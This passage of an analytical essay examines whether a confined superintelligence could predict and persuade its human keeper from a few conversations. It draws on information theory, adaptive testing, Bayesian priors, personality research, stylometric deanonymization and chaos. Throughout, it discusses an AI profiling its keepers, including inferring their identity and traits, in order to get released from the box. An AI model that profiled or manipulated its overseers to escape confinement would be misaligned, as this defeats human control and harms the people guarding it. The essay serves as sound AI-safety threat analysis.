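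*Estimating Skin Cancer Risk* reports a larger reduction in test length, in a simulation with 1,000 invented respondents. The adaptive test used about 10 to 16 questions instead of 30, depending on the answer format, and its scores correlated 0.93 to 0.96 with those of the full test. Much of that reduction was possible without adapting the questions to each respondent. With answers on a five-point scale, a fixed ten-question test reached a correlation of 0.952, compared with 0.958 for an adaptive test of the same length.

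These gains are far smaller than those in the lending example, where choosing the questions cut the number of answers needed from almost 3,000 to ten. One reason is that test designers have already thrown out useless questions, so the adaptive version is being compared with a good list rather than a random one. Another is that the imaginary lender had an exact limit and always answered consistently with it. Real people waver near their limits, so each answer only shifts the odds of where the limit lies.

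Adaptive tests of this kind usually place people on a scale for a predefined trait. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need one. The method trains a language model on sequences of questions and answers from many people until it can predict a person's next answer from the earlier ones. To evaluate a question, the model simulates the answers a new person might give and calculates how uncertain its prediction about that person would still be after each answer. It then selects the question expected to reduce this uncertainty most.

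In one of their examples, a student gets a problem about division and decimals wrong. A fixed test continues with more problems of the same kind. The adaptive test switches to division without decimals, and the student's correct answer indicates that the decimals are the difficulty. Wang and colleagues report that the method consistently beat the alternatives they compared it with in twenty questions, opinion polling and student assessment. They also expect it to improve as language models do.

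The method chooses questions to reduce data-limited error, because no question can reduce irreducible error. Wang and colleagues give the example of a survey designer who wants to know a person's answers to a thousand questions but has room to ask only five. If all the questions are yes-or-no, the five answers contain at most 5 bits, so the model can predict the thousand answers only where answers correlate in ways it has already learned from other people.

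A superintelligence that asked one yes-or-no question every 30 seconds could ask 600 in five hours and learn at most 600 bits. That is less than the 899-bit minimum that Fano's inequality gave for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely types. An open question can yield more than 1 bit, but the person answering decides what most of the extra bits are about.

### Thirty-three bits

Six hundred bits are far more than it takes to single out one person. Zheng and Meister note that each well-designed question in the game of twenty questions reveals 1 bit, so twenty of them distinguish about a million things (2²⁰). There are about eight billion people, and 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, so 33 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them if each answer halves the number of remaining candidates.

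The first ten minutes of small talk could reveal enough ordinary facts to nearly identify someone. Naming a home city of a million people gives 13 bits of identifying information. Adding sex and exact date of birth reduces the million to about 20 candidates.

The 33 bits pick out a person's entry in a list, but they are not enough to predict what the person will do. Knowing somebody's sex, city and date of birth helps little in predicting whether they would open a box. The information needed for that prediction has to be in the entry already. If a superintelligence had a complete and accurate description of all eight billion people, 33 bits would let it look up everything it could know about the person it was talking to, but nearly all of that knowledge would have come from compiling the list.

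If an AI with internet access identified someone by name, it could find years of their public posts, and an AI without internet access might recognise a writer whose work was in its training data. Either would be predicting from much more than a few conversations, so Wyeth's claim wouldn't apply.

### Unreliable answers

All these calculations assume that people answer accurately. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer carries at most 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits, where H(0.1) is the entropy of an event with a 10% chance. Near-certain identification then takes at least 62 answers instead of 33.

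Random mistakes in how people describe themselves are easier to deal with than flattering ones. If everybody claims to be honest, asking people whether they are honest yields no information. A consistent liar is as informative as a truthful person once the questioner notices the pattern. It is difficult to judge how firm keepers are when some exaggerate their firmness, others don't, and nothing else they say distinguishes the two groups.

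People can also be sincerely wrong about themselves. A keeper who has never heard a machine plead for its freedom can only guess how they would react. If their answer depends only on what they believe about themselves, then by the data-processing inequality it can't carry more information about their future behaviour than that belief does. If they have been in similar situations, asking what they did then avoids some of this problem.

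The research on adaptive questioning provides little evidence that it works when people don't answer candidly. *Estimating Skin Cancer Risk* simulated its respondents using the same kind of statistical model that the test relies on, so they couldn't be vain or evasive. The study of nurses compared a short questionnaire with a longer one, and a nurse afraid to report bullying might be equally guarded on both.

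Wang and colleagues' training treats the probability of each answer as independent of the order of the earlier questions, an assumption that matters even more for a boxed AI. It seems reasonable for school arithmetic, but a keeper may notice that the conversation keeps returning to guilt and loyalty, and answer guardedly from then on. Efficient questioning makes this more likely, because the most informative questions tend to close in on one subject. The AI could hide its purpose by asking indirectly, but indirect questions usually reveal less. If each yielded 0.11 bits, like the one about the sacking, the AI would need about five to learn as much as from one question that yields 0.53 bits.

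## How much does knowledge of people in general save?

Most of the calculations so far gave the learner a list of possible people and no idea which were likely. A real superintelligence would have learned from the words of billions of people, so it would know before the first message that most people hate being cheated and that someone who apologises twice in one sentence is probably nervous. It would only have to learn what sets this person apart. In Solomonoff's bound, K would then be the length of the description of those differences, which may be a small part of the whole description.

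The main objection to the fourth step of the argument, from little data to inaccurate predictions, is that a superintelligence would already have knowledge of people in general. Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much data this knowledge replaces.

### From the group average to the person

Hierarchical Bayesian estimation treats each person's tendency as one draw from a population. Suppose an AI is estimating how cautious a keeper is and can score each of the keeper's decisions for caution.

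It begins by studying many other people. It finds that the population average μ is 50, that people's own averages typically differ from this by 10 points (a variance τ² of 100), and that one person's decisions typically differ from that person's own average by 30 points (a variance σ² of 900). It then observes n decisions by the keeper, whose average is ȳ. Finally it combines the two sources:

estimate = μ + w(ȳ − μ).

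The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the AI ignores the keeper's decisions, and at 1 it ignores the population.

A low weight keeps the estimate too close to the group average for anyone unusual, which adds (1 − w)²τ² to the expected squared error. A high weight lets in the accidents of the particular decisions observed, which adds w²σ²/n. The sum is smallest when

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n),

which in this example is n/(n + 9). If the keeper's decisions average 70, the AI should estimate 52 after one decision, 60.5 after ten and 68 after 81.

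Knowledge of the population is as informative as nine of the keeper's decisions, which is where the 9 in n/(n + 9) comes from. To bring the expected squared error down to 50, an AI with no prior needs 18 decisions and an AI with this prior needs nine. To bring it down to 10, the first needs 90 and the second needs 81. The prior saves nine decisions in both cases, which is half the data needed for the rough estimate but only a tenth of the data needed for the precise one.

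People tend to weigh such evidence badly. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found that people choose the outcome that best matches their impression of a case and give little weight to how common that outcome is or how accurately it can be predicted. Both sophisticated and naive subjects did this. An AI that weighed the evidence correctly could therefore judge strangers better than most people do from the same data.

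The head start depends on how well the population matches the person. Suppose an employer picks keepers for their caution, so that keepers score 70 for caution on average and the public scores 50. An AI that starts from the public's average and watches nine decisions by a typical keeper will estimate that keeper's caution at 60 instead of 70. Starting from the average for keepers would work better, but there may be few keepers to learn from.

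### Single acts and averages

Psychologists also use the weight w to measure reliability. Suppose researchers score n decisions by each of many people, then another n, and correlate the two sets of averages. A person's two averages have only that person's tendency in common, so their covariance is τ². Each has a variance of τ² + σ²/n. The correlation between them, called the reliability R, is therefore τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), which equals w.

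For a single decision, the reliability is r = τ²/(τ² + σ²). If the units make the total variance of one decision equal to 1, then τ² = r and σ² = 1 − r. Substituting these and multiplying top and bottom by n gives

R = nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula independently in 1910. In the example, r is 0.1, so ten decisions have a reliability of 0.53, and reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes 81 decisions.

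Even a very reliable average may be of little help in predicting the next act. The table gives the AI's typical error, in points, when it predicts the keeper's next decision and when it predicts the average of the next 81.

| Decisions observed | Reliability | Typical error, next decision | Typical error, average of next 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31.6 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 31.5 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 30.8 | 7.6 |
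| 81 | 0.90 | 30.2 | 4.6 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 30.0 | 3.3 |

Observing 81 decisions more than halves the error in estimating the keeper's long-run average but hardly changes the error in predicting the next decision. If the AI could use only the keeper's caution to predict single acts, its predictions would be poor with or without a few conversations, mostly because single acts vary around the keeper's average.

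Personality psychologists spent years arguing about this difference. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) concluded that the field had been looking for consistency in the wrong places. Researchers had assumed that a conscientious person would be more conscientious than others in nearly every kind of situation, but they kept finding low correlations between situations. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb measured how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. He kept daily records of such things as how much of the time each boy talked at meals. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14.

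Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers should average each person's behaviour over many occasions. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* calls this a methodological answer to a conceptual dispute, and notes that Gordon Allport had suggested it earlier. If behaviour in single situations correlates at 0.14, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.77 for an average over all 21 situations. In Newcomb's data, then, a single act is a poor guide to another, as Mischel argued, but a person's average is fairly reliable, as Epstein argued.

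Mischel accepted that the averages show real differences between people, but he objected that averaging throws away the rest of a person's character. At another summer camp, for children with behaviour problems, he and his colleagues recorded aggression in several kinds of situation over many weeks. Two children with the same overall level could have opposite patterns. One might be unusually aggressive when other children approached to play, but calmer than most when told off by an adult. These "if … then" patterns were stable, so they can't have been chance.

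So some of the variance of 900 in the keeper's decisions may be learnable. Suppose 300 comes from stable reactions to particular kinds of situation and 600 from chance. An AI that knew only the keeper's average would have a typical error of 30 points on a single decision. Also knowing how the keeper reacts to that kind of situation would reduce the error to 24.5 points. The difference is data-limited error, but only data from the same kind of situation will remove it.

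The situation also affects how much an AI can learn from a conversation. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the errors in different observations are independent, but the errors in a thousand remarks made in the same situation aren't. Averaging the remarks removes the chance variation but leaves the situation-specific variance of 300, so their reliability as a measure of general caution is at most 100/(100 + 300), or 0.25. Five conversations, each in a different kind of situation, could reach 0.63. An AI can vary the situation within a conversation by disagreeing, flattering or asking for help, but it can't arrange most of what happens to a person in a week. In Wyeth's "a few conversations", the number of situations may matter more than the number of words.

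More recent measurements are less discouraging than Newcomb's. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that differences between people account for 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary personality states, such as how outgoing someone is at a given moment. If r is in that range, reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes 19 to 41 occasions. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found a share of 31% to 55% for daily behaviours. People's average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences also correlated 0.93 to 0.96 from one week to the next, much as Epstein would have expected. But data on personality states usually come from people's own reports, which may be steadier than what an observer would record.

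### A short list of weights

A learner can save much more than nine observations if each answer is evidence about many others, as it was when a thousand answers all followed from ten yes-or-no traits. In a low-rank model, everyone's answers depend on a few shared dimensions, and people can differ on each by degree. The model represents a person as a short list of weights on those dimensions, and a learner that has found the weights can predict the person's other answers.

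Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a model of this kind to fit a chatbot's responses to individual tastes. Each dimension is a function φ that scores a response, for example for brevity or formality. A user's overall score for a response y to a request x is

λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y),

where the λs are the user's weights and J is the number of dimensions. If one response scores d points more than another, the user prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose a user has a weight of 2 on brevity and −1 on formality, and one response is a point higher than another on both. Its overall score is then 1 point higher, so the model expects the user to choose it 73% of the time.

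The method learns the dimensions from many users who have judged the same pairs of responses. It first finds the few patterns that best reproduce their judgments, then adjusts the dimensions and weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a new user, it keeps the dimensions fixed and estimates only the weights. A penalty on large weights keeps them near zero until there is enough evidence in the answers to move them, as the prior kept the estimate of the keeper's caution near 50. The method also selects each new question by finding the pair of responses for which its prediction is most uncertain.

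Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 answers are enough to determine a user's weights. Fifteen chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. A separate model for each user, with no shared dimensions, needed about 25 times as much data. The saving is far larger than in the caution example because the method has learned from other people which answers go together.

But most of the tests used simulated people. In one, a language model simulated 84 users, each with two simple preferences, such as a liking for short responses. Responses tailored to a user beat untailored ones 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. However, identifying one user out of 84 takes at most 6.4 bits (log₂ 84), so ten well-chosen answers may have been enough just because the simulated users were so simple.

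The test with real people was small, with 28 volunteers who each compared 30 pairs of responses. The method learned from a volunteer's first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between a tailored response and the default response of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Volunteers preferred the tailored response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is a good result from 15 answers, but the volunteers never saw responses tailored to somebody else. Some of the wins may have come from tastes that most volunteers shared, and those wins should be credited to the population baseline.

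In a larger data set, adding dimensions beyond the sixth brought little improvement. This is weak evidence that six numbers describe a person's tastes, because the learner had only 40 answers per user, too few to estimate many more weights. A statistical analysis of the judgments also suggested about six dimensions, but language models supplied many of those judgments, and a language model's imitation of a person may be simpler than the person.

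A low-rank model leaves out anything about a person that isn't a combination of the shared dimensions. A keeper might refuse to open the box because of a promise to a former colleague. No weight on caution or kindness represents that promise, and more answers about those traits won't reveal it. Such peculiarities may have little effect on average accuracy, since each concerns only a few of a person's choices, but one of them may decide what this keeper does. If the keeper mentioned the promise in conversation, a superintelligence that understood its importance could correct the model's prediction after that single sentence.

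### When a crude prediction is the best one

One reply to Wyeth connected his remark with the research of Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies simple rules for making decisions. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) disputes the belief that more information and calculation always improve a prediction.

The main evidence is a comparison of prediction methods across 20 data sets. Each task was to judge which of two things ranked higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression calculated the best weight for each cue, such as a school's writing scores. Tallying gave all cues equal weight. Take-the-best checked the cues in order of how often each had been right, and used only the first one that distinguished the two schools.

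Regression fit the data it had learned from most closely. On new data, both simple rules predicted better than regression on average. Take-the-best looked up only 2.4 cues per judgment, compared with 7.7 for the other methods. When Gigerenzer and Brighton asked experienced decision theorists to predict the result, the theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

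The explanation is a trade-off between two kinds of error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method's predictions, averaged over many possible samples, would be from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions would change from one sample to the next, and noise is the error that no method can remove. Regression has little bias, but when data are scarce its weights depend heavily on which cases happen to be in the sample. Tallying uses equal weights, which are slightly wrong but stay the same from sample to sample.

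The caution example shows the same trade-off. If the AI ignores the keeper's decisions and guesses 50, its expected squared error is 100, all from bias. If it uses the average of five decisions as its estimate, the error is 180, all from variance. The weighted estimate has an error of 64, lower than either. An AI that can't weight the evidence properly should therefore ignore the keeper's decisions until it has seen more than nine of them.

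According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, early research suggested that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are ten or fewer examples for each cue, and when the cues overlap. All three conditions seem likely to hold when an AI has only a few conversations with a stranger. It would notice hundreds of details about the keeper, many of them related, but see very few decisions to test them against.

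A superintelligence would presumably predict at least as well as the simple rule, because it would give each detail the weight that the evidence justified. Good argued in 1967 that it is irrational to leave available observations unused. Gigerenzer's results are compatible with this principle, because ordinary regression has no prior to keep its weights near sensible values.

But the superintelligence's prediction would then be almost as crude as the rule's, so a much less intelligent system with a good rule of thumb could come close to it given the same few observations. To do much better, the superintelligence would have to know more than the rule's inventor about how people's traits and decisions are related. The research on heuristics doesn't establish a limit on that knowledge. It therefore supports Wyeth's view that a few conversations contain little information, but it doesn't answer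 the objection about priors.

### What writing reveals about its author

An AI can also improve its prior by working out what kind of person it is talking to. If age, occupation and home country together account for half of the variance in caution between people, an AI that knows all three starts with an expected squared error of 50 instead of 100, the same improvement it would get from observing nine decisions. If they account for only a tenth, knowing them helps as much as observing one decision.

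*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer personal attributes, such as where people lived, from what they had written online. The clues can be indirect, so people can give away where they live without meaning to, even if they leave out their address.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent that works out who wrote a news article by combining statistics about writing style with a language model's reasoning. Zhang and Zhang report high accuracy in various settings, particularly when the agent could also use a database. But journalists publish a great deal under their own names, which makes them easier to recognise than most people.

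*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) concerns online writing more generally. It cites a 2026 study by Tianshi Li on re-identifying people interviewed by Anthropic's AI interviewer. Those interviews are closer to a boxed AI's conversations than news articles are.

A boxed AI could infer that someone is probably a nurse in her fifties using only general knowledge of how people write and what they write about, which it can bring into the box. To infer her name, it needs some record that links the name to her writing or to facts she has mentioned. Cutting off the internet therefore does more to protect a keeper's identity than to hide what kind of person the keeper is.

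Zhang and Zhang also found that guided rewriting made authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning of their articles. Keepers could have another program reword their messages before the AI saw them. This would remove many stylistic clues, but the AI would still learn from the opinions and experiences they chose to share.

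## How predictable is a person when data are plentiful?

An AI that had read ten years of somebody's letters and messages would still make mistakes when predicting that person. Some of them would be irreducible error, just as a learner that knows a coin lands heads nine times in ten will still guess wrong about one flip in ten.

Wyeth's claim is about a shortage of data, so irreducible error is not evidence for it. If a predictor does badly after five conversations and would do just as badly after five thousand, the small number of conversations wasn't the problem. For survey answers, test-retest consistency (how often people give the same answer when asked again later) is a rough measure of irreducible error. Most other behaviour has no such simple measure, and the causes of error are harder to separate.

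### The fox and the hare

In one of the two replies to Wyeth, the AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel pointed out that a process can be simple to run and still be hard to predict. In his example, a fox chasing a hare may need a much more complicated mechanism to predict the hare's zigzags than the hare needs to produce them. If so, people could be hard to predict even if their minds are not the "little worlds" that Wyeth imagines.

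Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, describe a source of ones and zeros with only two hidden states, A and B. From A, the source emits a 1 and either stays in A or moves to B. From B, it either emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and returns to A. In the simplest version, every choice is a fair coin toss, so one bit of memory and a coin are enough to run the process.

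The fox sees only the ones and zeros. Whenever a 0 appears, it knows that the source has just returned to A. Suppose n ones follow. The source may have stayed in A throughout, or it may have moved to B at any one of the n steps and stayed there since. Each of these n + 1 histories took n coin tosses, so they are equally likely, and n of them end in B. The probability that the source is now in B is therefore n/(n + 1). From B it emits a 0 half the time, so

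P(next symbol is 0) = n/(2(n + 1)).

The chance that the next symbol is a 0 is zero after a 0, 1/4 after a single 1, and 1/3 after two. It keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it. An exact predictor must track how many 1s have appeared since the last 0, so it needs infinitely many states to predict a source that has two. Its average memory stays finite because long runs of 1s are rare. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives a figure of about 2.71 bits, compared with one bit for the source itself. According to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), infinitely many predictive states are normal for sources of this type, in which the same symbol can lead from one hidden state to two different next states.

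However, a predictor that settles for slightly less than perfection does almost as well with very little memory:

| What the predictor knows | Uncertainty about the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Only how common each symbol is | 0.811 bits |
| The last symbol | 0.689 bits |
| The last two symbols | 0.680 bits |
| Every earlier symbol | 0.678 bits |
| The source's hidden state | 0.5 bits |

Remembering one symbol gives more than 90% of the improvement that unlimited memory would give. If the task is just to guess the next symbol, memory doesn't help. The probability of a 0 never exceeds one half, so the best guess is always 1, which is right 75% of the time. Even a fox that could see the hare's hidden state would do no better, because the remaining uncertainty comes from a coin flip.

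Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove that short memories do well much more generally. Let I be the mutual information between everything a source has emitted and everything it will emit. Compare the ideal predictor, which knows the source and its whole past, with the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols. On average, the short-memory predictor's extra uncertainty about the next symbol is at most

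I/ℓ.

The idea behind the proof is that if a predictor does badly because it no longer has some information about the distant past, the symbol it predicted badly must contain some of that information, which it can use from then on. These errors can't continue for long, because the past contains only I bits about the future. In the table, the extra uncertainty is 0.133 bits with no memory, 0.011 with one symbol and 0.002 with two. Summed over all lengths of memory, it is about 0.15 bits, which is the source's value of I.

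If a source has k hidden states, I is at most log₂ k, even if the source's behaviour depends on events long ago. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a source that endlessly repeats a fixed sequence. In the earlier example of 1,000 coin tosses repeated forever, a predictor that already knew the sequence could nearly always find its place from the last 20 tosses.

So the fox's problem is less serious than its infinitely many states suggest. But the theorem may guarantee very little about people. If all of Landauer's billion bits affected a person's future behaviour, a predictor would need a memory of ten billion observations to guarantee an extra uncertainty below 0.1 bits. If only a thousand bits mattered, 10,000 observations would be enough.

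The short-memory predictor must also estimate how often each pattern leads to each outcome. With 20 possible actions and a memory of ten, there are about ten trillion patterns (20¹⁰), far more than anyone could observe in one person. Sharan and colleagues show that much less data would be enough in principle if the source has a modest number of hidden states. But under a standard kind of assumption about which problems are hard to compute, they show that no fast algorithm can predict well from so little data. A superintelligence with enormous computing power could therefore need far less data than a practical learner.

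Sharan and colleagues caution that their theorem is about average error. A predictor of English can have a low average error by getting words like "the" right while failing to follow the story. Similarly, most of the keeper's replies over an hour may be routine, and a predictor that predicted those well could still be wrong about the one reply in which the keeper agrees or refuses to open the box.

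### Being unpredictable on purpose

The hare's main protection is its coin. People trying to be unpredictable usually have no such source of randomness, and they are bad at it.

In 1953 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described what he called a mind-reading machine, a simplified version of one built by his Bell Labs colleague David Hagelbarger. A player repeatedly chose left or right, and the machine tried to predict each choice. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost, then repeated or changed the choice, then won or lost again. For each situation, it recorded whether the player had repeated or changed the choice the last two times it arose. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

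Most people lost to the machine in the long run. Someone who knew its rule could win 75% of the time by doing the same thing twice in each situation and then switching. Against this strategy, the machine alternates between real predictions, when the player always wins, and guesses, when the player wins half the time.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson later wrote a similar program that asked students to keep choosing between two keys at random. It counted which key had followed each pattern of five presses, and it predicted about 70% of their choices. For one student, who said he just used his free will, it was right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

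Practice and incentives help people behave more randomly. The psychologist Allen Neuringer reported in 1986 that people learned to produce sequences that passed statistical tests of randomness when they received feedback on those tests. In 1992 Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu found that people produced more random sequences when playing a competitive game than when simply asked to be random. A keeper who believes that an AI is trying to predict them might therefore be less predictable than the same person filling in a questionnaire.

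These programs worked with little data and almost no intelligence, which seems to count against Wyeth. People share habits, such as switching too often, and a program can learn some of a player's own habits from a few dozen choices. But 70% accuracy on a choice between two keys provides only about 0.12 bits of information per press, out of a possible 1 bit. We also can't infer much from meaningless key presses about decisions that people have reasons for. Those reasons can make a decision predictable with far more than 70% accuracy, or they can depend on something the predictor knows nothing about.

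A person who needs to be unpredictable can decide by tossing a coin, and then no amount of data about them would help predict the choice. But someone guarding a confined superintelligence would hardly be safer if they released it whenever the coin landed heads.

### Chaos and noise

Chaos can make a system unpredictable without any coin. Take a number x between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number in the result, and repeat:

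x → 2x mod 1.

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the first digit drops off. Suppose an observer sees only whether x is above or below one half, which is the same as seeing its first binary digit. If they have measured the starting point to 20 binary digits, or about one part in a million, they can predict the first 20 observations perfectly. Each step uses up one known digit, and after the twentieth they can only guess. A measurement a thousand times finer lets them predict ten more steps. AI Impacts describes this as a logarithmic return on better measurement.

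Each digit disappears from x once the observer has seen it, and for a typical starting point the digits already seen give no information about later ones. For a predictor with only behavioural data, the process is therefore equivalent to a fair coin, and the predictor's errors are irreducible. Someone who could measure x directly could avoid some of those errors for a while. Wyeth makes the same distinction between behavioural data and direct measurement by excluding microscopic access to the brain from the claim.

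Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued that chaos limits how well even a superintelligence could predict people. In his simplest example, pinball, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk, a loss of about 2.3 bits. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as the disks.

*Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), by Heninger and Aysja Johnson, argues that chaos limits how well a person can be predicted. No superintelligence could measure the exact motion of atoms without violating the second law of thermodynamics. If larger structures in the brain amplify the resulting uncertainty step by step, it will eventually affect what the person does.

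Heninger and Johnson find chaos at several of these steps. Single neurons of sea slugs and lobsters can fire chaotically. In a network of coupled neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Whether the retina responds chaotically to a flashing light depends on the flash rate. Below nine flashes a second, its response repeats with every flash. At faster rates it repeats every second flash, then every fourth, and above 15 flashes a second it becomes chaotic.

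Their clearest evidence for the whole human brain comes from epileptic seizures, during which uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, a measurement accurate to one part in a million would be useless after 6 to 10 seconds, and one a thousand times more precise would stay useful only 3 to 5 seconds longer. But they say a seizure is simpler than normal brain activity, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. They know of no evidence that the human brain amplifies quantum effects at the level of large molecules.

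The jostling of atoms in the brain does not necessarily affect behaviour. A computer is also made of jostling atoms, but its designers make each bit settle firmly on 0 or 1, so the jostling has no effect on the result. If some level of the brain averages out small disturbances in the same way, a predictor could ignore everything below that level. Heninger and Johnson doubt that the brain has such a level. But they reject the claim that people are unpredictable in general, since some human behaviour is easy to predict long in advance.

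A study by two neuroscientists at the Japanese institute RIKEN suggests that chaos may even help the brain calculate probabilities (RIKEN, *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking*, 2024). One of them, Taro Toyoizumi, told Medical Xpress (2024) that researchers have seen something like a butterfly effect after disturbing a single neuron, but that the matter is still debated.

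The brain may also be less chaotic when it has something to respond to. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is chaotic until the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, and then becomes regular. According to an article in Nautilus, a stimulus makes neurons fire less variably in a surprising number of species. A question from an AI is also a stimulus, so if people work the same way, chaos should affect a keeper's idle thoughts more than their answer to a question they have a settled view on.

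Even strong chaos in the brain needn't make decisions unpredictable. If a keeper would refuse to open the box in 99% of cases despite small fluctuations in their neurons, even a perfect brain scan could remove only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the decision. Fluctuations matter most when someone is close to undecided. They could also change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision.

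This resembles the difference between weather and climate. AI Impacts agrees that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact path is not. *Chaos in Humans* adds that chaotic systems can switch between kinds of behaviour, and that the statistics then change unpredictably too. People do sometimes act completely out of character, but showing that chaos is the reason would take evidence about behaviour, and most of Heninger and Johnson's evidence is about neurons.

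The LessWrong essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to imply that humans can't plan well either. Humans can plan because the world contains plenty of regularity, and nobody has shown that they have already found most of it. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from chaos that a superintelligence could not outwit humanity, but some details of a person's behaviour may still be beyond any predictor, however intelligent.

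### Could anyone copy the relevant details?

Aaronson asked in a 2013 essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, whether anyone could ever learn enough about a living person's brain, without harming the person, to predict what they will do. He would accept probabilities as predictions. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the odds exactly, so he counts the atom as predictable in the sense that interests him. A person would be unpredictable in a deeper sense if nobody could calculate even the odds of what they will do.

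Whether a scanner could record enough about a brain to predict a person depends on how small the relevant details are. If the strengths of synapses and the firing of neurons determine the odds of what a person will do, some future scanner might record them all. If the odds also depend on the quantum states of particles, a scanner that records enough may be impossible even in principle. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state usually disturbs it. Aaronson regards the question as open and doesn't claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

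Aaronson asks whether a different kind of data could remove some of the errors that no behavioural data can. Neither answer would help a boxed AI, because it has only the conversation.

### Where people go

Some researchers have tried to calculate an upper limit on predictability directly from records of behaviour. The best-known attempt is a 2010 study of human movement by Chaoming Song and colleagues, who used three months of phone records from 50,000 people. These records show the nearest mast each time a person uses the phone. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) points out that this is only a rough record of where people go.

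*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) explains the method. Song and colleagues estimated the entropy S of each person's next location given all their earlier ones. They then used Fano's inequality to turn it into Π, the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach from that history. If the person visits N places, Π is the solution of

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) is the entropy of an event with probability Π. For someone who visits 50 places, an entropy of 0.76 bits gives a ceiling of 93%. That was Song and colleagues' result for most people, and it hardly varied with how far they travelled, provided that they ranged over more than about 10 kilometres.

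Much of the 93% ceiling on predictability comes from people staying where they are. Somebody who changes place four times a day is in the same place as an hour earlier for 20 hours out of 24, so always predicting "no change" is right 83% of the time. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) found that the ceiling drops to about 71% for actual movement. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites a study that obtained 81% to 85% by considering only the places a person could reach next, and another that found a ceiling of 85% in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, when one might expect habits to have broken down.

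The method can also set the ceiling too low. It estimates entropy from how well a computer can compress the record, and *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) explains that with short records this usually overestimates entropy, and so lowers the ceiling. In at least one study, the researchers' predictions were more accurate than the ceiling they had calculated. They attributed this to people whose habits had changed during the study, although changing habits should make a person harder to predict.

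Even an exact figure would limit only predictors that use nothing but the person's past locations. A predictor that also used the person's calendar could exceed it. If someone has booked a first trip to Oslo for next week, their phone records give no sign of it, but the airline has a record of the booking.

### What people write

A boxed AI is more likely to be predicting words than places. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) applied the same kind of analysis to about 31 million public posts by 13,905 Twitter users. It grouped the users into 927 networks, each centred on one user and the 15 people that user mentioned most often.

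A typical user's earlier posts left about 6.6 bits of uncertainty about the next word, equivalent to choosing among about 100 equally likely words. Fano's inequality limited the accuracy of predicting that word to about 53% on average. Guessing at random from the typical vocabulary of about 5,000 words would be right 0.02% of the time.

The posts of eight or nine of the user's contacts gave as high a ceiling on predictability as the user's own posts. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of contacts gave a ceiling of 61%, and adding the user's own posts raised it only to 64%. Bagrow and colleagues conclude that someone who deletes their account may leave behind 95% of what the platform could use to predict them.

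Some of this predictability does not depend on friendship, since everybody writes English and many people discuss the same news. To check this, Bagrow and colleagues replaced each user's contacts with other users' contacts, or with random posts written at about the same times. The ceiling still reached 51.2%, so about four fifths of the 64% requires no data about the user or anyone the user knows. This strongly supports the objection that general knowledge can replace much of the data about an individual, at least for predicting the next word.

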